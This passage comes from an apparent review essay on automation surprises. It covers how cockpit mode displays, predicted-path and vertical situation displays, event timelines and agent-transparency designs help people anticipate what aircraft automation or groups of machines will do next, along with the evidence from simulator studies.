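Better training has practical limits too. People in airline training told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building "a system that takes more time than we have for training people". One response was to teach a basic set of modes and leave pilots to learn the rest on the job, so courses could end up covering the easiest parts. When training methods improved, economic pressure tended to produce shorter courses instead of better-prepared pilots.

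An airline could overcome some of these limits by spending more, but training can teach only the rules a machine follows, and the machine's next step also depends on its current data. A pilot at Schiphol who knew that the autothrottle relied on the left radio altimeter would still have had to notice that this altimeter was wrong. Feedback also depends on training, since the "HOLD" label in the Asiana cockpit could help only a pilot who knew what it meant.

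*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, beyond automation to training, procedures and design. The idea also applies to new displays, since a poor one gives pilots something else to learn and monitor.

### When people ignore the feedback

Giving people more information may achieve little if they miss what they already have. Pilots in the simulator studies never looked at many of the mode labels, and some looked at an important one and did nothing. Norman saw a similar problem when he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the turned control wheel, despite having read the report on the original incident.

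Woods and Sarter answer that data can be present without being observable. A slowly turning wheel is hard to notice, so it is a poor test of what good feedback could do. This is reasonable, but if researchers blamed poor observability every time people ignored a display, no experiment could show that feedback did not help. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to specify beforehand what the display should enable people to do, such as name the next mode or correct an input before the aircraft leaves its path.

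Klein and colleagues divide a successful message into four steps: the recipient attends to it, perceives its content, understands it and acts on it. A colleague who gets no response can repeat the message or rephrase it. A mode label looks the same whether or not the pilot has understood it, so its designer has to anticipate failures at every step.

More information can also do harm. Woods and Sarter warn against adding a new indication or alarm for each problem as it arises, because crews would then have more symbols and sounds to sort through. Woods's slides report a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people's performance depending on how difficult the problem was, and explanations from the AI did not improve the joint performance of the people and the AI. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, since explaining a recommendation is different from forecasting a machine's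 next step, but it is a good reason to measure whether extra information helps.

The rule that greater autonomy calls for more feedback is easier to defend if "more feedback" means that people can learn more, with less effort, about what the machine will do. A design could do this by replacing several indications with one.

### Seeing the problem is only half of it

A display may show the supervisor in good time that the machine is about to do the wrong thing. Woods and Sarter point out that this is not much of an improvement if the only remedy is to take over by hand.

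The supervisor must then either let the machine carry on without using what the supervisor knows, or switch it off and do the whole job alone while the situation gets worse. Woods and Sarter compare this to working with a partner who offers only "either you do it or I'll do it". They say that studies in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation found this to be a poor way to cooperate.

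Pilots sometimes should switch the automation off, and one comment from airline training was that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". Woods and Sarter also heard about crews who waited too long, trying to make a mode do what they had programmed when they should have changed to a more direct way of controlling the aircraft.

Directability gives a supervisor choices between these extremes. The supervisor might control one part of a task in detail and leave the rest to the machine, or make a general correction and let the machine work out the details. Woods and Sarter acknowledge that designing for this whole range is difficult, because the right level of control depends on the person's goals and the situation.

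The feedback also has to come early enough for people to use these controls. If a pilot needs ten seconds to enter a new instruction but the display gives only five seconds' notice, disconnecting the autopilot may be the only option that is fast enough. The designer could fix this by showing the forecast earlier or making the instruction quicker to enter.

Directability without observability can cause trouble. The captain who missed 5,000 feet redirected the autopilot easily. Christoffersen and Woods therefore want designers to build in both properties from the beginning. People need to see what the machine will do if they leave it alone and what it will do if they change its instructions. The pilots who received a new runway could enter it easily, but they needed to know before confirming it that their altitude restrictions would disappear.

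## Displays of the next mode and flight path

Pilots can correct a mode change before it takes effect only if the cockpit shows them that it is coming. Woods and Sarter doubted that minor changes to the mode annunciator would achieve this. They wanted new displays that met three criteria:

1. They should show transitions, so that pilots notice events and changes of mode.
2. They should show the future, including what should happen next and when.
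3. They should form patterns that pilots can check at a glance, without reading each item and putting them together.

The standard annunciator gives poor feedback about mode changes. It shows a transition by changing a few letters, and shows the future only by naming an armed mode. The label doesn't indicate when the armed mode will take over, or whether it ever will. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a crew who selected a mode that would take over once the aircraft was within about 7.5 nautical miles of its programmed track. The aircraft never got that close, so the autopilot kept flying a heading, and the crew probably didn't realise.

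The labels also don't form a pattern. To find out whether the automation is controlling a Boeing 777's speed, a pilot reads the autothrottle label. If that label isn't "SPD", the pilot must also read the pitch mode label, because the pitch mode can control speed too, and then check that the autopilot is on.

Woods and Sarter used the moving map as their model of a good display. It draws the programmed route as a line, with a symbol for the aircraft. Pilots can see where the route goes next, and a gap between the symbol and the line shows that something is wrong. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, Hutchins describes a captain who reprogrammed the route during a climb but forgot to arm the mode that would follow it. The aircraft flew about two miles past the route before the captain saw the gap on the map and turned back.

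The map helped the captain recover but had not prevented the mistake, because it showed the route in the computer while the autopilot was following a heading. A display of the plan shows what the automation will do next only if the automation is going to follow the plan.

### Changing the labels

The least disruptive approach is to keep the text but improve its wording. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tried this on the MD-11, whose annunciator showed how the automation was controlling the aircraft. "PITCH" and "IDLE" together meant that the engines were at idle and the autopilot was holding the speed by raising or lowering the nose.

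The original annunciator showed the same two words, "PITCH" and "IDLE", for more than three different behaviours. If air traffic control kept the aircraft high for too long, the automation would descend at close to maximum speed to get back to the planned path. If the planned path was too steep, it would hold a lower speed until the path flattened out. In the paper's example, only the target speed differed on the display, at 355 knots in the first case and 340 in the second. The new annunciator displayed "LATE DESCENT" or "DESCENT OVERSPEED" instead.

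These labels came from the flight management computer's logic for choosing a mode. The computer did not normally send that information to the display, so the researchers had to add a wire to the simulator.

Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew from Portland to Seattle in the simulator, with an experimenter as the second pilot. One group used the ordinary annunciator. A second group used it after spending about two hours on a computer tutorial about vertical navigation. The third group took the tutorial and used the new annunciator. The researchers stopped the flight eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. Pilots also used a cardboard-style slide rule to build the annunciation they expected to see next.

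| Measure | Ordinary display | Tutorial | Tutorial and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours on the MD-11 | 1,672 | 1,022 | 604 |
| Correct about the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Correct about the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Correct about the next altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |
| Correct parts of the next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The group with the new display did best on every measure despite having the least experience on the aircraft. But much of its advantage over the untrained group could have come from the tutorial. The fairest test of the display compares the two groups that took the tutorial, and they did not differ significantly on the questions about the current and next situations. The only significant differences on those questions were between the group with the new display and the untrained group.

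Feary and colleagues found that pilots with the new display were significantly better than both other groups at building the next annunciation. However, these pilots had a slightly different task. They chose one behaviour label, which the researchers counted twice, while the other groups had to choose two separate control modes.

The new wording mainly helps pilots answer "Why is it doing that?" It also helps them predict the next mode when a flight follows the usual order of climb, cruise and descent, but surprises often happen when something interrupts that order. Some pilots were uncomfortable with losing the words "pitch" and "thrust", and one did not find the new labels intuitive.

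Many pilots may not regularly look at the labels, however good the wording is. Feary and colleagues also surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots at Federal Express. Only 59% said they always or usually used the annunciator to monitor the automation, compared with 98% for the speed display and 94% for the altitude display.

In a 2018 experiment, researchers therefore put some of the information where pilots already look. They added a green border on a Boeing 777 display around each value that the automation was actively controlling, such as the airspeed. The border shows only whether the automation is controlling that value now, but this is useful to know. In the Asiana accident, the airspeed would have had no border while the autothrottle was in "HOLD".

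Twelve qualified pilots and eight aerospace engineers watched five simulated situations with both designs and called out changes in speed, altitude and mode labels. With the borders, they took shorter looks at the display and rated their workload lower, but their pupil size, another possible sign of workload, did not differ significantly.

Shorter looks suggest that the display was easier to read. They don't show that people understood the automation better, and the experiment emphasised noticing that a label had changed over knowing what it meant. Sarter and Woods had seen some pilots in the 737 trainer take minutes to notice that an indication had disappeared, and a missing border could be just as easy to overlook. The borders also give no information about the next mode.

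A drawing can show both what the aircraft is doing now and what it will do next. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presents an annunciator that uses small pictures. An aircraft with its nose down represents a descent at 250 knots, and the same picture shows that the automation will capture 5,000 feet. For turns, an unbroken line means no change of mode is planned. Such pictures are easier to take in than two codes, but pilots need a picture drawn to scale to see where along the route the change will happen.

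### Drawing the path from the side

A vertical situation display shows the aircraft from the side, with distance along the bottom and altitude up the edge. It complements the moving map, which shows the route. *An Integrated Display for Vertical Situation Awareness in Commercial Transport Airplanes* (1986) proposed such a display because the altitude, selected altitude and flight path angle were scattered around the cockpit and pilots had to combine them mentally.

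Vakil, Hansman and Midkiff (1995) at MIT came to a similar conclusion from incident reports, which was that vertical automation in particular needed better feedback. They drew up requirements for a display in *Impact of vertical situation information on vertical mode awareness*. Vakil (1996) then built and evaluated a prototype in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*.

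*Staying Ahead of the Automation* (Prevot and Palmer, 2000) describes a version of the vertical situation display for managing descents and climbs in the busy airspace around airports. Prevot and Palmer, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, evaluated it in a simulator. *A vertical situation display for automated aircraft* (Prevot and Crane, 1999) also reports an evaluation, using complete simulated flights.

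A vertical display is harder to get right than a map. Woods and Sarter called it a four-dimensional problem, since a useful display has to account for time as well as position and height. An aircraft's descent depends on its speed and thrust and on the wind, any of which may change before the next waypoint.

Boeing offered a vertical situation display as an option on the 737 in 2003. It later became an option on the 777, 787 and Airbus A350, according to *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State* by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues. The display shows the planned path and a straight line from the aircraft's nose that represents its current angle of climb or descent. Pilots can use it to check whether they are following the plan and where they will end up if nothing changes.

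The display's straight line is misleading when the flight path is about to change. The display also omits the next mode, even when the automation has already determined it.

NASA's trajectory prediction system combines the settings of the flight management computer, autopilot and control panel with the aircraft's performance and the wind to predict where the aircraft will go over the next five minutes. It draws this path as a green line next to the magenta line of the planned path. A green circle labeled with the new mode marks each point where the mode will change.

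### One descent on two displays

A descent with invented numbers shows what the prediction adds. An aircraft at 19,000 feet is 24 nautical miles from a waypoint that it must cross at 11,000 feet. It covers five nautical miles a minute and descends at 2,000 feet a minute, so it can reach 11,000 feet in four minutes, with 48 seconds to spare.

The crew have programmed the restriction correctly, but the altitude on the control panel is still set to 13,000 feet from an earlier clearance. The automation will not take the aircraft below that altitude. For simplicity, the example ignores the gradual part of the level-off.

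| Time | Distance left | Altitude | Text annunciator | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 24 miles | 19,000 feet | Descent mode active, altitude capture armed | The green line levels off at 13,000 feet and passes 2,000 feet above the restriction |
| 3:00 | 9 miles | 13,000 feet | Changes to altitude hold | The green line is flat |
| 3:48 | 5 miles | 13,000 feet | Altitude hold | The green line is flat |
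| 4:48 | 0 miles | 13,000 feet | Altitude hold | The aircraft misses the restriction |

With the text annunciator, the first clear sign of trouble is the label change at three minutes. The crew then have 48 seconds to notice, lower the selected altitude and start down again at the same rate. With the predicted path, they can see the problem as soon as the descent begins, and have three minutes and 48 seconds to fix it. The circle marking the altitude capture also indicates the cause.

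Without the new display, a careful pilot could find the mistake at the start by comparing the altitude on the control panel with the one in the flight management computer. With the predicted path displayed, the pilot doesn't have to make this comparison, because the difference appears as a gap between two lines. This meets Woods and Sarter's second and third criteria.

The missed level-off in the MD-88 simulator would have been a harder test for such a display, since the captain had no time to read anything before turning the wheel. But NASA's display updates its predicted path immediately after a pilot's input, so the line would have changed from levelling off at 5,000 feet to climbing through it several seconds before the aircraft got there.

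### What happened when crews used the prediction

Etherington and colleagues tested the system with ten crews from three US airlines in a simulator with displays like those of a 787. The crews flew from Washington to New York, and the arrival required them to cross the waypoint CAMRN at 11,000 feet and 250 knots.

The planned descent was steady at about 290 knots, with a shallower section near the end to slow down. Air traffic control then asked the crew to slow down early. This put the shallow section first, so the aircraft was soon above the planned path. The automation would lose the extra height and meet the restriction at CAMRN without help, but the straight line on an ordinary vertical situation display made it look as if the aircraft would be too high there.

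In contrast to the invented example, the simpler display here warns of a problem that doesn't exist. Without the prediction, every pilot extended the speed brakes (panels on the wings that add drag) until the aircraft was back on the planned path. The prediction showed pilots that this was unnecessary, and leaving the automation alone saved 500 pounds of fuel over a descent of 8,000 feet.

Pilots rated the system's acceptability at just over 6 out of 7. Its usability scores averaged 81.5 and 85 out of 100 for the two crew roles, just inside the range the researchers counted as excellent. First officers gave it 6.8 out of 7 for improving their awareness of the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height).

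The study is weaker evidence that the display prevents surprises. Most of its results are opinions, and it had no scenario designed to surprise pilots with an unexpected mode change. The researchers had also shown the pilots a video of the same arrival and the same request to slow down, then let them practise it. Some pilots may have left the speed brakes alone because they remembered what to do from the video or the practice.

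Even so, many pilots forgot about the prediction when their workload rose and went back to using the speed brakes. Etherington and colleagues expected more training and daily use to help. They may be right, but pilots most need a display that works at a glance when they are busy. A few pilots said there was too much information at first or found the map cluttered, and the researchers recommended removing the text from the map.

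The prediction assumes that the crew will not change the flaps, landing gear or automation settings, so it can be wrong when a pilot plans to change them. A false height reading like the one at Schiphol could also produce a false prediction, and showing it as a neat green line might make the error more convincing.

### Putting the display and controls together

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wanted to replace the mode control panel. He had trained on two modern airliners and watched more than 300 hours of airline flying from the cockpit's spare seat. One recurring problem was that pilots programmed a route in one place, selected modes in another and checked the result in a third.

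A programmed departure route from San Diego limited aircraft to 8,000 feet to keep them clear of military traffic. On one flight, air traffic control lifted the restriction, and the crew set 14,000 feet on the control panel but left the old limit in the flight management computer, so the aircraft began to level off at 8,000 feet. Hutchins watched five departures on this route in Boeing 757s, and the level-off surprised three of the crews.

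The Integrated Mode Management Interface would have shown both altitudes together. It had a side view with a map underneath, on which it drew the programmed route from the flight management computer and the targets that pilots set with knobs. Altitude restrictions appeared as "goal-posts" that turned amber if the aircraft was not going to meet them.

Small icons replaced the text codes. An aircraft icon meant that the automation was using pitch, and an engine icon meant that it was using thrust. The icon beside the speed scale showed which of the two was controlling speed, and the icon beside the altitude scale showed which was controlling the vertical path. Icons were green for active modes, white for armed modes and blue for available modes. If the automation was about to leave a mode to protect the aircraft, the icon turned amber.

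Pilots selected a mode by touching its icon, and unavailable modes did not appear. Hutchins had seen a first officer press a speed button five times without knowing it could not work in the current mode. To follow the programmed route, a pilot would touch the next waypoint on the map, and so have to see where it was. This could prevent the sharp, unexpected turns that happened when crews rejoined a route with the next waypoint almost beside them.

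As designed, this interface was the most complete answer to Woods and Sarter's criteria, and it also addressed directability, but it received only a preliminary evaluation. The team took 102 displays and actions from a simulated flight between Phoenix and Los Angeles and checked that the interface could represent them all. They installed it in a NASA simulator and began testing in the summer of 1995. They also planned to compare it with the existing cockpit using 747-400 airline pilots, but the simulators went out of service that autumn, and the grant ended before the simulators were available again.

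Nobody knows whether the design would have reduced errors. Hutchins thought that it looked too busy and that touching small icons might be unreliable in turbulence. Pilots would also have had to learn what each icon's shape, position and colour meant, which could have caused new mode errors.

### An interpreter for the existing cockpit

In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposed a less ambitious change, an "interpreter" display that would leave the existing equipment in place and show in a simple graphic what the automation was doing. It would let pilots answer two of Wiener's questions, "What's it doing now?" and "What will it do next?"

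The design drew on a review of earlier attempts. Mumaw concluded that a handful of new interfaces had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. In 2006, Mumaw, Boorman and Prada had reported an experimental evaluation of a new autoflight interface. The 2024 paper *Integrating Rigorous Qualitative Methods into the Design* says that Mumaw had also classified incidents and accidents by what had confused the crew about the automation's state.

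Mumaw described the evaluation of the interpreter display as initial work, so the display is promising but unproven. It also adds another screen for pilots to check. If its interpretation of the automation were wrong or late, pilots would have to decide which display to believe.

NASA tested related ideas in *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020). The study, which Mumaw worked on, compared two new displays with a cockpit modelled on the 787. One display, called "Automation Does What?", was meant to make pilots more aware of the future flight path. The other showed how the automation was configured. The comparison relied on guided discussion and pilots' comments, which can reveal a confusing design but are a poor guide to how often a display would prevent an error.

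Another NASA simulator study, *Evaluation of Technology Concepts for Energy, Automation, and System State Awareness*, used 13 airline crews. It included displays of the automation's current and expected future state, guidance for recovering from stalls, and displays of faulty data systems.

### Why cockpits changed so little

By 2021, researchers had been describing the same problems for more than three decades. Mumaw wrote that the interfaces on the newest airliners had nevertheless changed little, and blamed economics.

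Manufacturers want different versions of an aircraft to share a type rating, the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular type. An airline can then easily move pilots between versions. A very different interface could put the shared rating at risk.

Certification is another obstacle. Regulators have already approved the old annunciator, even though it may be confusing. A manufacturer has to convince them that a new display is safe, and an unfamiliar design makes approval less certain.

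Airlines would also have to pay to train every pilot on the new display, and pilots who moved between old and new aircraft would need to remember both displays.

These costs help explain why Mumaw's "Plan B" is an extra display that airlines could add to existing aircraft. They also fit the history of the vertical situation display, which added a picture without changing the controls and became an option on the 737 seventeen years after the 1986 proposal. Hutchins's interface, which replaced the mode control panel, never got past preliminary testing.

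Airlines also dealt with difficult automation by limiting its use. Hutchins reported that Southwest had put metal covers over the buttons for two navigation modes on its 737s, and that United did not teach the vertical one in its training centre. A rule against using a mode costs much less than redesigning it, but the airline loses the mode's benefits.

Weak evidence may also be part of the explanation. Manufacturers could more easily justify the expense if they had strong evidence that a new display prevented errors, but much of the available evidence consists of small studies, pilots' opinions and unfinished evaluations. Gathering better evidence would also cost money, so the two problems reinforce each other. Etherington and colleagues suggested that fuel savings could help pay for displaying a predicted path, even on older aircraft. Those savings might persuade an airline more easily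 than a reduction in surprises, which are frequent but rarely serious.

The Garmin autopilot of 2026 gives some support to Mumaw's account, though it is only one system. It still indicates altitude hold with a flashing text label that appears as the transition happens, much as on older annunciators.

Research has moved towards helping pilots plan around problems. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, studied displays for airliners that might fly with smaller crews. A map, a side view, and a display of time and speed showed how weather, restrictions and equipment failures affected the routes and airports that a crew could still use. In tests with 32 airline pilots and four scenarios, the displays led to better-informed decisions, though not necessarily faster ones.

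The dissertation supports replacing codes with pictures, though it does not test whether pilots can predict a mode change. With current displays, pilots struggled to locate the coordinates from coded weather warnings on a map, and sometimes overlooked good options as a result. The new displays drew the dangerous areas directly.

The pictures also made it easier for pilots to act without thinking a situation through. Reitsma found that pilots sometimes avoided a coloured area or airport without fully understanding what was wrong with it. Similarly, a predicted flight path could lead pilots to trust the green line and stop checking the settings behind it.

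## Plan timelines and projections for supervising several machines

A predicted flight path shows where one aircraft will go. Someone who supervises several machines also needs to know which one will change next and how the change will affect the others. A surprise can come from any of them, including one the supervisor hasn't looked at for several minutes.

In Björklund and colleagues' study, each simulated 737 flight had about 35 mode changes, and the pilots left many mode labels unchecked even with only one aircraft to watch. Four machines that changed modes as often would produce about 140 changes in the same period.

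One machine can pose the same problem if its parts interact. In the re-analysis of eighteen aviation cases that Woods summarised, connections between automated systems could spread a failure that would otherwise have stayed in one place. Complexity could also hide that two supposedly independent backups would fail together. At Schiphol, a crew that read both mode labels correctly would still have had to work out the combined effect of an autothrottle and an autopilot that relied on different altimeters.

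With adaptive automation, the next change can also depend on the supervisor's workload. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that take over more work when a pilot seems overloaded and hand some back when the pilot has little to do. Such a system might judge workload from the pilot's heartbeat, brain activity or eye movements, which pilots can't easily monitor in themselves. The review recommends displaying what the automation is deciding and doing now and in the near future, and signalling clearly when and why control is about to shift between pilot and automation. It bases these recommendations on the literature rather than on tests of a particular display.

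### What a status list leaves out

A person supervising several machines needs to know more than the current state of each one. In an invented example, a survey drone is mapping a road, a ground robot is waiting to drive along it, and a relay drone is carrying the robot's radio signal. The drive takes five minutes, and the robot stops if it loses the signal.

| Machine | Status at 10:00 | Next change | Expected time | Condition |
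|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey drone | Mapping | Flies home | 10:06 | The map is complete |
| Ground robot | Waiting | Starts driving | 10:07 | A one-minute check of the map shows a clear road |
| Relay drone | Holding position, battery at 34% | Leaves to recharge | 10:09 | The battery falls to 25% |

Nothing in the status column looks wrong, but the relay drone will leave two minutes after the robot sets off, and the robot will stop with three minutes of driving left. A supervisor who can see the whole table has nine minutes to send another relay drone or delay the robot. A supervisor who sees only the status column may get no clear sign of trouble until the robot stops, and could easily then look for a fault in the robot.

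Now suppose wind delays the map by four minutes. The robot won't be ready until 10:11, but the relay drone will still leave at 10:09 because its departure depends on its battery. A fixed schedule would still show the robot's old time. To stay accurate, a display has to track the conditions each machine's timing depends on and recalculate the times when they change.

Showing dependencies also leaves the supervisor with fewer possibilities to consider. A plain list of four events, A, B, C and D, leaves 24 possible orders. If every order is equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. If the display also shows that A must come before B, and C before D, only six orders remain and the uncertainty falls to about 2.6 bits.

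### From message lists to timelines

Control rooms commonly show events in a message list, which adds a line of text whenever something happens. The list keeps the events in order, but two messages a second apart can look much like two an hour apart unless the operator compares the times.

In 1991, Scott Potter and David Woods proposed event-driven timelines to improve on message lists. A timeline places each event along an axis at the time it occurs, so bursts of activity and long gaps are easy to see. If each machine has its own row, a supervisor can also see when a change in one closely follows a change in another.

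Potter and Woods also worked on a NASA project about software that manages faults as they happen. *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) drew on NASA's existing systems to recommend better interfaces. Timing matters in this work because one fault can set off a series of others. For example, a leak may be to blame if the pressure in a pipe drops before a pump stops, but the pump itself is a more likely cause if it stops first.

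Some timelines cover only the past. *Improving Awareness of Automated Actions Using an Interactive Event Timeline* (2013) presents one for digital tabletops, large touchscreens that people can plan around together. Users could fail to understand how or why the automation had changed something, so the timeline let them go back through its actions. A 2015 summary with the same title describes a case study with a collaborative board game. This kind of timeline is better suited to answering Wiener's question "Why is it doing that?" than "What will it do next?" It can still help with prediction if it also keeps old forecasts, because a supervisor can compare them with what happened and judge how much to trust the next forecast.

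Other timelines show plans, which astronauts and ground controllers on the International Space Station programme use to manage schedules, resources and automated systems. For periods when the Lunar Gateway, a space station near the Moon, had no crew, NASA planned to manage it by adding tasks and goals to a timeline used by its control software. This kind of timeline provides both observability and directability because people can read and change the plan in the same place. Hutchins wanted pilots to be able to do the same in airline cockpits.

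Ordinary mission timelines often show little about how events constrain each other. If the robot's departure appears only as a mark at 10:07, a supervisor can't tell that it depends on the map. The designer could draw an arrow between the two, but arrows become hard to follow when there are many.

Events that may never happen are harder to draw. The robot might have an instruction to return to base if the road is blocked. Like an armed mode, this instruction has a condition but no expected time. The timeline could show it as a branch, but branches multiply quickly. Three machines with two possible next steps each have eight combinations, and if each step can lead to two more, there are 64. The designer has to leave some of them out, and one of those may surprise the supervisor.

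### The What's Next Diagram

In a December 2025 presentation, Woods proposed the What's Next Diagram for tracking what a group of software agents will do next, given the other events and activities under way. He said it was necessary for keeping up when the pace of events changes.

The diagram combines a way of drawing future activity with techniques for computing it. The computation matters because a drawing soon goes out of date. In the three-machine example, the software would have to work out that a delay in mapping postpones the robot's departure but not the relay drone's.

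Woods lists three ideas for organising the view: "local-out perspectives", "regional-around perspectives" and a "dynamic field of interest in time". The names suggest a local view starts from one agent and works outwards to whatever affects it, while a regional view covers everything happening in an area. A supervisor might use the local view to check what could stop the robot, and the regional view to see what will change in the next ten minutes. A dynamic field of interest would presumably change the period the diagram covers, since ten minutes may be too long in an emergency and too short on a quiet day.

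The idea is still at an early stage. Woods applied it to automation surprises and linked to an online demonstration, but wrote that only custom examples existed, with no tools for building the diagrams in scalable architectures. He reported no experiment comparing supervisors with and without the diagram.

Scale is likely to be a serious obstacle. One of Woods's examples of tangled dependencies is the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which a breakdown in one part of the cloud computing system disrupted many apparently unrelated services. Nobody could keep a hand-drawn diagram of such a system up to date. Software could do it only if each component published its next steps and their conditions in machine-readable form. The diagram would still omit unknown dependencies, which are the ones people most need help with.

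A forecast can also fail because a machine becomes unable to carry out its plan. Woods's presentation includes a related idea, "capacity for maneuver", which concerns adapting before an agent runs out of room to respond. Showing a machine's remaining room to respond alongside its forecast could reveal that it is silently compensating for a problem. For example, an autopilot might plan to hold altitude for another hour, while the growing corrections needed to keep the wings level will bring it to its limit in five minutes.

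### Plans, reasons and projected outcomes

People who manage several unmanned vehicles may work through a planning agent, which is software that proposes which vehicles to send and what they should do. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model to specify what such an agent should show. The model has three levels:

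1. **Current plan:** the agent's goals and what it is doing or proposing.
2. **Reasons:** why it chose this plan, including the constraints it took into account.
3. **Projected outcomes:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive a situation, understand it and project how it will develop. For the ground robot, the current plan might be to take the north road, and the reason might be that this road is the shortest. The projection might be that the robot will arrive at 10:12, with a one-in-five chance of losing the radio signal on the way.

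Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. One display showed basic information about the plan, another added the agent's reasons, and the third showed all of this plus projections and uncertainty.

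The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. A participant who always accepted that choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to recognise when to overrule the agent.

As the displays showed more information, participants performed better, trusted the agent more, and found it easier to use. Their response times and workload did not increase. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that such improvements came with slower responses and more work.

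The experiment isolates the effect of reasons fairly well, since they were the main addition to the second display. It is a weaker test of projections because the fullest display introduced them together with information about uncertainty, so an improvement with that display could have come from either. A forecast that the robot will arrive at 10:12 helps people plan, while a warning that the forecast is doubtful might lead them to choose the backup.

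In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Kimberly Stowers and colleagues tested displays that all included the plan and the reasons for it. One display added projections, and another added both projections and uncertainty. This design can show what projections add to reasons, but because every display gave reasons, it cannot show how well projections work alone. That would be useful to know because a person watching several machines may have time to read a forecast but not an explanation.

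Greater visibility does not always help people catch mistakes. Iowa State University's *Information Automation* describes research with pilots on the quality of the information given to automation, the visibility of its processing, and the complexity of the display. Pilots seemed to have difficulty detecting poor information even when they could see much of the processing. Poor information reduced their trust in the automation, but greater visibility offset this. A display that restores trust without helping people find the error could therefore make them more likely to act on poor information.

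The two results may be compatible. In Mercado's experiment, participants could compare the agent's plan with information from outside the agent, such as the commander's wishes. A pilot who sees how a system processes bad data may have nothing to compare it with, and each step can look reasonable. The three-level model would have the same weakness if an agent based its plan, reasons and projections on one faulty sensor.

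### Choosing a plan and anticipating a change

Participants in Mercado's experiment had to judge a proposal. They knew when a decision was due, and the agent showed them the options. A coordination surprise usually develops later, while the machine is carrying out a plan and the supervisor may be doing something else. Nothing prompts the supervisor to check whether the plan is still valid.

Someone can therefore do the first task well and fail at the second. For example, many of the 747 pilots whose aircraft failed to descend had entered the new cruise altitude correctly but were surprised by its later effect.

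A projection shown before a mission could contribute to a surprise. A supervisor who approves a plan with an arrival time of 10:12 will probably keep expecting the robot at that time, even if the relay drone's battery drains faster than usual and the projection is no longer correct. The display has to update the forecast and make the change obvious, which depends partly on alert design.

Sometimes the best update the software can give is that its forecast is no longer reliable. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein and Woods describe drivers who turn on their emergency blinkers to show others that their actions have become less predictable. A similar mark on a vehicle's row in a timeline could show the supervisor which machine to watch, even if the software could not predict what the machine would do.

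Researchers could test anticipation better by interrupting people while several machines are carrying out their plans and asking which machine will change next, when, and what could prevent it. They could also introduce a delay and record whether people correct the resulting problem before it affects the mission. Comparing a status list, a timeline with times only, and a timeline with conditions would show which information helps people anticipate changes. Feary and colleagues did part of this for one aircraft when they stopped a simulated flight and asked pilots what the aircraft would do next.

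### What a display needs to make automation predictable

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives designers fourteen rules of thumb covering how people and machines detect events, make sense of them, adapt, shift between perspectives and coordinate.

One rule is that displays should let people "reasonably predict" what the automation will do. For this, a display has to help them work out:

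- what data the automation is using now, and what it is doing with them
- what data it is likely to receive next
- what it is likely to do in response
- how the automation itself may be changing over time

For the relay drone, the current input is a battery level of 34%, the expected future input is 25% at 10:09, and the response will be to leave. An update that raised the threshold for leaving from 25% to 30% would matter because the drone would then leave earlier than an experienced supervisor expected.

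A display should also show the current mode, what the automation does and aims for in that mode, and what would make it switch to another. This is much more than a standard mode annunciator shows.

A third rule deals with automation that is wrong without detecting it. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest showing the data the automation uses beside other data about the world, its current priorities beside the alternatives, and its model of the situation. At Schiphol, a display could have shown the two altimeter readings side by side and marked the one the autothrottle was using. This partly addresses the problem of a neat forecast based on bad data, because people can check the forecast against independent information.

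Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, meaning how strongly they push people towards a conclusion. They count any recommendation as at least moderately assertive because it can change how people approach a problem, and they advise designers to use the least assertive display that works. A planning agent that marks one plan as its first choice therefore pushes the supervisor towards that plan. If the choice is wrong, the supervisor could be worse off than if the agent had presented two plans equally.

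The heuristics began with a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners then used a preliminary set to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised the set. Thirteen new practitioners, with 1 to 25 years of experience in human factors or design, each used the revised set to evaluate two technologies. They scored each technology from 1 to 5 on how well it followed each heuristic, explained their scores and commented on the heuristics' wording. The researchers used these responses to revise the set again.

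This process tested whether practitioners could understand and apply the rules, but not whether a display with high scores leads to fewer surprises. Jalaeian and colleagues write that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. Theory, the accidents and the simulator studies support the prediction rule, but a designer who follows it still has to check that people can predict what the particular machine will do.

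Each added machine makes it harder to follow all the rules at once. Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to organise data without reducing them, so that people can see the overall situation and the details together. With four machines, a full account of each one's data, conditions and likely next steps might not fit on a screen, let alone be readable at a glance. Software could show only the machine that seems most likely to need attention, but a wrong guess would hide the machine that actually needed it.

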